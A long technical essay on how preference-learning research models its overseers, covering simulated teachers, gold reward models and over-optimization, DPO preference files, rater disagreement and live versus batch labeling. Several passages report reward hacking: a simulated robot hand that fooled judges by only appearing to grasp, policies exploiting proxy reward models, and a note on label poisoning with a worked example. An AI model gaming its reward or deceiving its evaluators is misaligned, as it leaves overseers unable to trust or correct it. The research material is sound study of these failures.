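In the `imitation` library and in B-Pref's perfect teacher, the right answer is the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people instead judge clips by how good the decisions in them were.

In one example, a character on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two good moves and another shows two bad ones. Both have a return of −2, so a teacher that adds up rewards has no preference, but most people would presumably prefer the good moves. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad has happened in it so far.

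Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by *regret*, which measures how much the actions cost compared with the best possible ones. When chance plays no part, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the clip's return and V is the highest total reward that anyone could still earn from a given position. Suppose that both grid clips start five steps from the goal, so V(start) is −5. Two steps toward the goal leave three to go, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away leave seven, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of return, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the good moves a 98% chance of winning.

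To test the regret model, researchers collected people's preferences in a delivery game on a grid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Regret predicted people's choices better than return did, and reward functions learned with the regret model produced policies that fitted human preferences better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learning algorithm assumes they add up rewards. The algorithm then learns how each action compares with the best available one and treats this as the reward.

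If people do judge by regret, adding noise to a return-based teacher won't make its choices more like theirs, because it would still prefer the car speeding toward the wall in most comparisons.

The regret standard assumes that the overseer can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when the overseer is not an expert. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge by either standard, depending on their training or the interface. The two standards agree when clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions, so the choice of standard matters more for short clips of robots than for one-off answers from a chatbot.

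The same paper contains an argument in favor of mistakes. If declining a gamble earns nothing, a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal chances is worth taking, because its average payoff is 0.5 points. If the prize were 9 points, the average would be −0.5 and declining would be better. A perfect teacher that compares individual outcomes would answer in both cases that winning beats declining and declining beats losing, so no number of these answers could show whether to gamble.

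A teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry formula does reveal the difference, because it errs less often when the outcomes are further apart. At imitation's default temperature, it would wrongly rank declining above winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9 and once in 60,000 if it were 11. A researcher would need tens of thousands of comparisons to tell these rates apart. Near-perfect accuracy like that timokau reported can therefore make the size of the difference between outcomes hard to detect, as well as making the test too easy.

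### Another model as the truth

Unlike the reward for a simulated pendulum, the quality of an essay has no known formula, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one reward model as the truth in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as this *gold reward model*. It labeled 100,000 pairs of completions, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

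The overseer in this experiment was never wrong, because the gold model always chose the completion it scored higher, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the choices at random, with probabilities based on the scores, but this gave noisier results.

As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the proxy score suggested further progress. Gao and colleagues measured the distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

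Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could go further before its answers got worse.

Over-optimization can therefore happen even when the overseer makes no mistakes. The labels matched the gold model's scores perfectly, but the proxies were trained on a limited sample and had to extrapolate to unfamiliar text.

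Gao and colleagues also explain why random errors in a proxy would do less harm. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing answers with high scores still improves quality, though by less than it raises the score. When quality and noise vary equally, quality improves half as much as the score. In this case, more optimization never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they observed to systematic errors on unfamiliar kinds of answers. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and then apply this rule to answers that are already far too long.

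Random noise in the labels can become systematic error in the reward model, which may learn false patterns from the wrong labels. This may explain why over-optimization appeared in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator in which prompted language models act as annotators, only after its developers added noise to the labels. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxies were much smaller than the gold model and may already have had enough systematic errors without added noise. The simulator in the 2024 paper *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* scores both answers with a reward model, then chooses between them at random with probabilities based on the scores, so it makes most of its mistakes on close pairs.

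Researchers still use gold reward models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They call this a "real-world annotation setup", although the annotator is a model. They derived a new scaling law that accounts for the proxy's accuracy, which depends on the amount of preference data. The law fitted the results closely, with R² values of 97% to 99%, and held across different noise levels.

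DPO and similar methods train no separate reward model, so there is no proxy score to compare with a gold one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) instead treats GPT-4's judgments as the truth and measures how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 also fitted these win rates well. This suggests that the rise and fall occur with more than one judge and training method, though both judges are language models.

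Models may share faults that people don't have. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real settings if reward models are strongly correlated with one another. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident prose, the experiment will record confident prose as an improvement. The setup also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation.

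### Human and scripted labels compared

For simulated robots, researchers can directly compare labels from people with labels from a scripted teacher. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained the same reward models on both kinds of label, using a scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true return. They provided most of the human labels themselves by watching pairs of three-second clips.

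Their own reward model, the Preference Transformer, considers earlier events in a clip and gives some moments more weight than others. They compared it with a standard network that scores each step separately and with an LSTM, a network with memory. The table shows average scores for policies trained on four datasets of hopping and walking robots, on a scale where 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert.

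| Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| LSTM | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

A researcher with only scripted labels would choose the LSTM, while one with human labels would choose the Preference Transformer. But this ranking is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 29 to 38 points on one hopping dataset with scripted labels. The two simpler models' drop with human labels also comes entirely from the hopping robot. On the walking datasets, they did about as well with human labels as with scripted ones, or slightly better. On robot-arm tasks, all three models scored about three to five points lower with human labels.

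Kim and colleagues also compared the labels and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher preferred the one where an ant-like robot was closer to its goal, although the robot had flipped over. The human preferred the other clip.

Some of these disagreements arose because the human judges and the script followed different rules, not because either made a mistake. The written instructions told the judges to mark down a robot that had flipped or was about to fall, even if it had traveled farther. The hand-designed reward did not fully capture these events. Because the benchmark scores policies by that reward, it may penalize a policy for learning what the people were asking for.

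The table omits a maze task because its environment has a bug, which An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. The recorded data are based on a goal that changes from one episode to the next, but the test environment always uses the same goal. When they corrected the environment, the scores of existing algorithms collapsed.

An and colleagues also compared human and scripted labels, and the difference sometimes went the other way. Their method, which learns a policy from preferences without a reward model (but is not DPO), did about equally well with both. The Preference Transformer also did about equally well with both when they trained it with IQL, the algorithm Kim and colleagues had used. When they used CQL instead, it did much worse on scripted labels than on human ones. Scripted labels are therefore not always easier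 to learn from than human labels, and researchers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

These two comparisons overlap, because An and colleagues reused some of the human labels from the earlier paper. In both cases, the human judges were researchers who knew the tasks well. Kim and colleagues avoided crowdworkers, whose labels can be noisy. Their comparison thus shows that experts and reward formulas can disagree, but it doesn't measure how often inattentive annotators choose the wrong label by accident.

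### What the error models leave out

The simulated teachers in imitation and B-Pref answer each question using a few settings and the true rewards in the two clips. B-Pref's thresholds also depend on the policy's average return, but nothing else about the history of the run affects an answer. A gold reward model takes only the prompt and the completions as input. None of these designs makes the error depend on who is judging or how long that person has been working.

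Researchers can remove many of a simulated teacher's mistakes by repeating the question, because each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. If they ask B-Pref's Mistake teacher about the same pair three times and take the majority answer, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and with five answers it falls below 1%. But a person who wrongly believes that longer answers are better will probably make the same mistake all five times. Asking other people might help, but researchers can't use the simulated teachers to measure how much, because these teachers have no individual opinions.

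Fatigue is also missing, so the Mistake teacher is as reliable on question 2,000 as on question 1. If a person's error rate rose steadily from 5% to 15% during a run, the average would still be 10%, but 63% of the mistakes would fall in the second half. Later questions in both libraries tend to show the behavior of a more advanced policy, so a tired person would be least reliable when the differences may be hardest to see.

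A few extra lines of code could simulate a teacher who tires, by making imitation's gatherer count questions and raise its error rate as the count grows. Choosing realistic error rates would be harder, because someone would first have to measure how quickly people tire.

The policy's influence on the overseer is a more serious omission. In the 2017 work on human preferences, a simulated robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, which fooled the human judges because they saw only the video. A simulated teacher that reads the true reward can't be fooled by appearances, so the same experiment with such a teacher would not have revealed the problem.

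If the policy finds text that the gold reward model overrates, the experiment would count this as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that can. Later experiments have studied policies that mislead people.

### The case for a known truth

Even so, simulated teachers let researchers measure things that human judgments leave unclear. A person's choices don't reveal the reward behind them, so when a policy trained on those choices does badly, it's hard to tell whether the person made mistakes or wanted something unusual, or whether the algorithm is at fault. Lee and colleagues could separate these explanations because they knew the true reward and changed one weakness at a time. When PEBBLE did worse with the Mistake teacher than with the Oracle teacher,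 the wrong labels were the only systematic difference.

Simulation also saves a lot of time. The largest budget in B-Pref's robot-arm experiments was 20,000 comparisons per run. At the 2017 contractors' pace, one person would need 17 to 28 hours to make them. Ten runs would take 170 to 280 hours, because the policy generates new behavior in every run and so each run needs new answers.

Human experiments are even more expensive when the effects are small. To estimate within two percentage points, at 95% confidence, how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's, a researcher needs about 2,400 independent comparisons. An over-optimization curve requires many such estimates.

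The gold model also let Gao and colleagues test a prediction. They chose their formula for best-of-n sampling after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000. Hiring people to judge that many answers per prompt would probably be too expensive.

These advantages are strongest when the question is about the algorithm itself, such as whether it can tolerate a 10% rate of random errors. They are weaker when researchers want to find the best algorithm for use with people, because the ranking of algorithms may change with the source of the labels, as it did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

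Human labels for that purpose can take little time to collect. Kim and colleagues needed no more than ten minutes of human time for most of their datasets, and one to two hours for the rest. This was enough because they labeled recorded behavior, so they could reuse the same labels for every reward model and every repeated run. An and colleagues later downloaded some of those labels to test a different method.

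## The overseer as a file of finished labels

An and colleagues could reuse someone else's labels because each judgment was already a row in a file. Many language model developers also train from such files. A batch labeler finishes work before training starts, and the trainer receives only what the file format can record.

### The preference record

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the data that TRL accepts, defines a preference record with three text fields: a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected completion. Its example has the prompt "The sky is", the chosen completion "blue" and the rejected completion "green". Some datasets have no separate prompt field and repeat the prompt at the start of both completions.

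TRL accepts this record for both of the usual routes: training a reward model first, or using DPO directly.

Thinking Machines' *Learning from Preferences*, part of the documentation for the training service Tinker, describes the same two routes, with preferences that may come from people or from a model. The row looks the same either way, so a researcher can't tell from it whether a person judged the pair.

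### Where the overseer goes in DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward r while staying close to the reference model. A constant, β, sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. For any reward, the best policy under this goal is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a completion, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion, so it is too expensive to calculate. Solving for the reward gives

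r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. With y_w for the chosen completion, y_l for the rejected one and σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the DPO loss for one row is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the formula gives 50% and the loss is 0.69 for every row. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen completion 8 times as likely as it was and the rejected one a quarter as likely. The relative change is a factor of 32, the formula gives 59%, and the loss falls to 0.53. Reaching 73% would take a factor of about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce that factor, because a completion's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With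 two completions of 200 tokens each, a change of about 2.5% per token in opposite directions is enough.

The formula represents the overseer only by which completion is y_w and which is y_l. DPO gives a row more weight when the model ranks the pair the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But if a row is wrong and the rest of the data has taught the model the right answer, the wrong row gets more weight than the correct rows around it.

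### What the row leaves out

| Missing from the row | What a researcher can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Who judged | Remove a careless rater's answers or compare groups of raters |
| When | Separate early comparisons from later ones between better answers |
| How long the judgment took | Look for rushed answers |
| How sure the rater was | Give close calls less weight |
| Disagreements and abstentions | Separate contested pairs from clear ones |
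| What the rater was shown | Check whether the rater saw other options, instructions or sources |

Some of this information is lost only when somebody prepares the file for training. *MultiPref*, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, has four judgments of each pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. Each judgment includes the strength of the preference and separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair, to imitate typical RLHF data collection, and ignored ties, which made up 26% of the judgments. A conversion example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* deletes the original dataset's ID column, which a researcher might have used to trace a row back to its source.

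Suppose five raters compare two pairs of answers, each labeled A and B. All five pick A in the first pair, and three pick A in the second. If the developers take a majority vote, each pair becomes one row with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. The loss on each row keeps falling as the predicted probability of A approaches 100%, so training pushes the prediction toward 100% in both cases.

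The developers could instead write one row per vote. If p is the predicted probability that A wins, the average loss for the 3–2 pair is then

−(3 log p + 2 log(1 − p)) / 5

which is lowest when p is 0.6.

| Votes for A and B | Majority row | Target for A with the majority row | Target for A with one row per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | A chosen | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | A chosen | 100% | 80% |
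| 3–2 | A chosen | 100% | 60% |
| 2–3 | B chosen | 0% | 40% |

If one rater on the 3–2 pair changes from A to B, the target drops from 100% to 0% under majority voting, but only from 60% to 40% with a row per vote. Real models don't reach 100%, because they learn from many rows at once and training stops early. Still, majority voting gives a contested pair the same target as a unanimous one, even though a 3–2 vote is weak evidence that people prefer A. Five people voting by coin toss would split 3–2 one way or the other 62.5% of the time and all agree about 6% of the time.

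TRL's format allows several rows for the same pair, and the imitation library can store the split as 0.6, since its labels are numbers from 0 to 1. Users can therefore keep the minority votes, although the software makes it easiest to record a single winner.

### How batches replaced live labeling

Christiano and colleagues had people label clips while training continued. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried live labeling for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a particular style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Workers for Scale AI, a labeling company, read four completions at a time and picked the best.

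The software requested labels fastest at the beginning. By the halfway point of the run, it needed three quarters of the labels it would collect during training. It kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for the labelers, paused training if the answers fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times.

Collecting labels during training was difficult. Labeling, reward-model training and policy training all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process. The team often had to switch to stored labels to find a fault, then switch back. Quality control was also difficult because Scale had to return answers quickly. By the time it identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers. When choosing a completion, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labelers only about 40% of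 the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

The labelers may also have rewarded copying, which is an easy way to keep a summary accurate. The summarization models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts. Ziegler and colleagues said they missed this problem partly because quality control is difficult with live labels.

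Live labels did seem to help with summaries. Labelers preferred the model trained on them to one trained on labels collected in advance for 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. There was no real difference on the style tasks. The summary results are noisy, though, since labelers also preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000 for 60% of Reddit posts.

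Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches as a compromise. Developers would collect labels on the current model's answers, train a reward model, and then train the policy while the reward model stayed fixed. They could then collect another batch of labels on the improved policy's answers. Labelers would have more time, and developers could work on each part separately.

The same paper describes a bug that the labelers might have stopped. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Flipping only the reward would probably have produced gibberish, but flipping both made the model write fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labelers' standards. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers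 were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line.

A preference file makes a similar accident possible. If a programmer swaps the chosen and rejected columns, DPO will train the model on the reverse of every preference while keeping its output close to fluent text. No labeler will be there to see the results or stop the training.

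*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), OpenAI's next summarization project, switched to batches. The team sent labelers large sets of comparisons and retrained the models on everything collected so far. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 40%, because labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four. The team had also begun to train labelers closely, answer their questions in a shared chat room and give them regular feedback, so batching alone doesn't explain the agreement. Labelers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred.

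Batches of labels can still track a changing model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 14 weekly batches with more than a million comparisons in total. As the model improved, raters called far more pairs nearly equal. A row from the last batch may therefore be a much closer call than a row from the first, but the three-field record doesn't show the difference.

DPO made it easier to stop after one batch of labels. Rafailov and colleagues noted that developers would want to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting their own. If the model that wrote the completions isn't available, they first train a reference model on the preferred completions. In that case, the overseer has never judged anything written by the model in training.

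### Old answers and fresh ones

*Offline* training uses a fixed file of labels, while *online* training uses judgments of answers the current policy has just written. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains why offline training can do worse than online training. The policy learns from text the reference model wrote, but once deployed it has to continue from its own text, which may be quite different.

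Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by varying how often the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on chat prompts and on mathematics. A reward model judged the chat answers and a verifier judged the mathematics. The chat scores below show how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer on the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusted for length.

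| Updates to the answering model | Chat | Mathematics (Math500) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | Unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every step (online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Online training clearly beat offline training, but updating every ten steps worked almost as well as updating every step. This is somewhat encouraging for slow overseers. The chat runs took about 32 steps to go through their 1,000 prompts, so ten steps cover roughly 310 prompts. A full run of 1,500 steps would need 150 such batches, and if people took a day to label each batch, labeling would last five months. Meta's 14 weekly batches were much less frequent.

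These experiments also gave online training an overseer that could judge any number of new answers. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found a smaller advantage for online training when both kinds of training used the same judge. A 70-billion-parameter model won 85.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons after online training and 81.0% after offline training. The paper adds that online training isn't necessarily better if developers have only a file of human labels, because they then have to train a reward model to judge the new answers.

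That reward model may explain part of the online advantage. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) gave offline and iterative DPO the same initial labels from a gold reward model. Iterative DPO trained a separate reward model on these labels, used it to judge the policy's new answers, and ran DPO again, for three rounds in all. It reached an average win rate of 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO, but took 2.67 hours instead of 0.92.

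They then trained a separate reward model and used its probabilities to soften the labels in the original file, without generating any new answers. This took 1.55 hours and gave a win rate of 68.0%, which closed half of the gap. New answers may account for much of the other half. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) had earlier found that neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data could explain the gap on its own.

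TRL's trainer for online DPO replaces the file of labels with an overseer that judges answers instantly. According to Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, it needs only prompts and a judge or reward model. In Hugging Face's own tests with summaries, online training beat offline training at all three model sizes, with win rates of 80% and 70% respectively for the largest model. A developer can thus get judgments of new answers with very little code, as long as a machine makes them.

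### When raters disagree

Two studies of MultiPref show that recording a single winner for each pair can hide a lot of disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of its pairs, excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure was 24% for HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with three to five raters per pair.

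Three of the researchers read samples of these disagreements to identify their causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift had 356 and 53 words. Mistakes in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from vague questions or differences in taste, and more careful raters would not eliminate it.

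Keeping every vote helps less than the 3–2 example suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on all the individual labels. On pairs without real disagreement, the majority-label model gave its higher-scored answer a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the other model. But both models' probabilities were about as far from 50% on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every vote had lowered the model's confidence in general without helping it identify the pairs people disagree about. The researchers got better results with reward models that predict a range of scores instead of a single one.

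Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was internally unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Most other pairs require a rule for breaking ties within a group, and the rate of opposite winners over the whole dataset ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule. A "majority label" from a small, even number of raters can therefore depend heavily on how ties are broken.

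The six models in the dataset ranked the same with either group's labels. Jha calculates that this was partly luck and that a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing somewhere. Three LLM judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A claim that a judge matches human preferences is hard to interpret if the file doesn't record which humans wrote the labels.

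Some evidence suggests that a single label per pair is enough for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat system in commercial use, tested reward models trained on single reviews, including conflicting ones. The models did well on test pairs where several reviewers agreed, presumably because errors and unusual preferences partly cancel out over many examples. But on test pairs with only one review, they looked hardly better than untrained models. So developers may be able to train on single labels but still need several per pair to measure progress. Even with several labels, a test limited to pairs where reviewers agreed can't show how a model handles contested ones.

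### Wrong labels and poisoned labels

Preference files also contain ordinary mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on a full dataset and then flipping every label that differed from the model's prediction. This flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, and 20% in OpenAI's summarization data. DPO models trained on the altered files improved more than models trained on the originals, which suggests that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. But flipping also removes minority tastes, and a test based on majority taste would count that as an improvement, so the result does not mean that a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong.

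DPO may be especially prone to learning mistakes in the labels. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained models on randomly flipped labels, the DPO-style model memorized them completely, while a separate reward model built on the same network did no better than guessing. In a real file, most rows follow some pattern, so the difference is probably smaller.

*Label poisoning* means deliberately changing labels to influence what a model learns. The attacker could be a rater or someone with access to the file, and doesn't need to change the text of any answer. Suppose 400 of 50,000 rows concern one topic, and an attacker swaps the chosen and rejected answers in 300 of them. More than 99% of the file is still intact, but three quarters of the labels on that topic are reversed.

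TRL's "robust" version of the DPO loss lets users specify the probability that a label is wrong. The same probability applies to the whole dataset, which suits random labeling errors but not an attack concentrated on one topic. Setting it to 0.6%, the true share of swapped rows in this example, would barely change what the model learns about the topic.

Knowing who judged each pair is more useful if the attacker is a rater. In 2019, Scale mixed questions with known answers into its workers' tasks and removed people who did badly on them. With rater IDs in the file, developers could also delete all of one person's judgments later, instead of having to find the bad rows one by one. Publishing IDs carries a privacy risk, since judgments on sensitive topics can reveal a person's views. Using random codes instead of names would reduce the risk, though someone might still identify a rater from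 a long enough list of judgments.

### The case for files

Lambert names two main difficulties with preference data: collecting it is complicated and expensive, and developers need judgments of their own model's answers. A public file solves the first problem but doesn't provide those judgments. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, released 64,832 comparisons that anyone can now use without hiring labelers. Such a file can allow a small research group to run an experiment it otherwise couldn't.

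A file of labels also makes comparisons fair. TRL's DPO trainer has fifteen settings for the loss, and a researcher can test them all on the same judgments. With a live overseer, the labels could differ between runs, so one setting might do better only because it received more favorable labels. Another group can also use the file to repeat the experiment years later, when the original raters are no longer available.

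Extra time can improve the labels as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models improved substantially across its benchmarks when the training data were verified and the annotators had clear guidelines. But the trained annotators kept finding pairs where they could not confidently pick a winner. Researchers could measure the disagreements in MultiPref only because someone had saved them in a file.

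### Datasets that keep the raters

Recording more than which response won mostly requires adding columns to the dataset. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several judgments per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Individual judgments can easily be lost. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2's first release contained only average scores, and that NVIDIA added the individual ones later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that the first release also left out the examples with the most disagreement.

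PRISM, a 2024 dataset, links each conversation to the participant who rated it, so researchers can study how preferences vary from person to person. But each conversation has only one participant, so no two people ever judged the same answers. As Jha found, the dataset therefore can't show whether two groups would disagree about a particular pair of answers. To separate differences in taste from differences in the questions people got, researchers need both rater IDs and judgments of the same answers by more than one person.

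The standard trainers would not use rater IDs anyway. TRL's documented preference format has no field for them, and its DPO loss does not account for differences between raters. Some research code does use them. ResponseRank, for example, can group comparisons by annotator. To make TRL learn a separate error rate for each rater, a researcher would have to find a dataset that still has the IDs and then write a new loss.

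## The overseer as a service that answers later

In live labeling, people answer while training continues. Christiano and colleagues made this work for simulated robots and Atari games, and their paper gives detailed figures on the results. Two years later, OpenAI's language-model team found live labeling so troublesome that it switched to labeling in batches.

### The 2017 labeling pipeline

Labeling, reward-model fitting and policy training ran in parallel, so a slow answer delayed only the reward model's next improvement. Meanwhile, the policy kept training with the existing reward model.

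The contractors who served as the overseer booked slots in a spreadsheet and answered through a web page. Their instructions warned that the server might run out of clips and told them to wait a minute and refresh the page if it did.

The system asked most often at the beginning. For Atari games, it collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy and then asked at a rate roughly proportional to

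5 / (5 + T)

where T is the number of frames so far, in millions. The rate falls to half its starting value at 5 million frames and to a tenth at 45 million. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model early on and saved some questions for situations it met later. People followed it only approximately, because they worked at uneven speeds. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular because one contractor departed from the schedule.

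| Tasks | Human comparisons per run | How they did against synthetic comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robots | 700 | Between half as efficient and equally efficient, but clearly better on a four-legged robot |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Similar or slightly worse in most games, and often about as good as 3,300 synthetic ones |

Human labels did better on the four-legged robot, apparently because people were told to prefer clips where it stood upright, and this hint helped. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the policy did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, where short clips can be confusing, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level.

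Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels often did worse in the games: mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and the uneven pace of labeling, which can concentrate the answers on a narrow range of situations. A simulated teacher that answers at once can imitate the mistakes and disagreements but not the uneven pace. The experiment can't separate the three causes, and each human result comes from a single run.

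"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested what happens when all the labels come from the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Policies can change a great deal between answers. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Meanwhile, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, or nearly five minutes per comparison, according to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences*.

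In the Atari experiments, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones had enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 were no longer in use. This simple staleness rule measures a label's age by the number of newer labels, so if the contractors stopped labeling for a day, no label would expire, however much the policy changed.

The labor was cheap. Five hours of labeling for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing cost about $25.

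### Open code for live labeling

OpenAI released its own version of the system, rl-teacher, in August 2017. *Gathering human feedback* describes three main components: a reward predictor, an example agent and a labeling website. Excluding the agents, the system has fewer than 1,000 lines of Python.

According to the *rl-teacher* instructions, the training program first records clips of random behavior and uploads them to cloud storage. It then waits until someone has labeled the initial comparisons. The example uses 175, which would take 9 to 15 minutes at the contractors' pace. After fitting the reward model to these labels, the program requests another comparison every few seconds and no longer waits for the answers.

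If the screen is blank because a clip isn't ready, the website's instructions suggest waiting or pressing the "Can't tell" button to move on. A researcher who wanted to know how often people can't judge a pair would therefore have to separate presses caused by confusing behavior from those caused by slow uploads.

Matthew Rahtz's reproduction of the 2017 work, *learning from human preferences*, sometimes discards questions but never answers. The policy's process puts a clip in the queue only if the queue is empty and discards it otherwise, because clips are easy to produce and the policy should never stop. Answers are valuable, so the labeling program waits for space in the queue if necessary.

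In Rahtz's example with Enduro, one person took an hour to give the first 500 preferences. Fitting the reward model took another half hour, and training the policy while collecting more preferences took an hour. With saved preferences, the whole job took about half an hour, so even a researcher labeling at home has a strong reason to save preferences and reuse them instead of collecting them live.

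Toloka's *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, a tutorial from a crowdsourcing company, connects paid workers to the imitation library. The code turns pairs of fragments into videos and posts them as tasks. It checks every minute whether the workers have finished. Training waits until they have, so the crowd counts as an instant oracle in the terms used here, even though it is slow.

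The tutorial's example collects 9,000 comparisons, mostly in batches of 100, so training pauses roughly 80 times to wait for crowd workers' answers. Toloka recommends assigning three to five workers to each pair and paying each worker one or two cents per page of tasks. With five pairs on a page, the workers' pay for the whole run would total $54 to $180.

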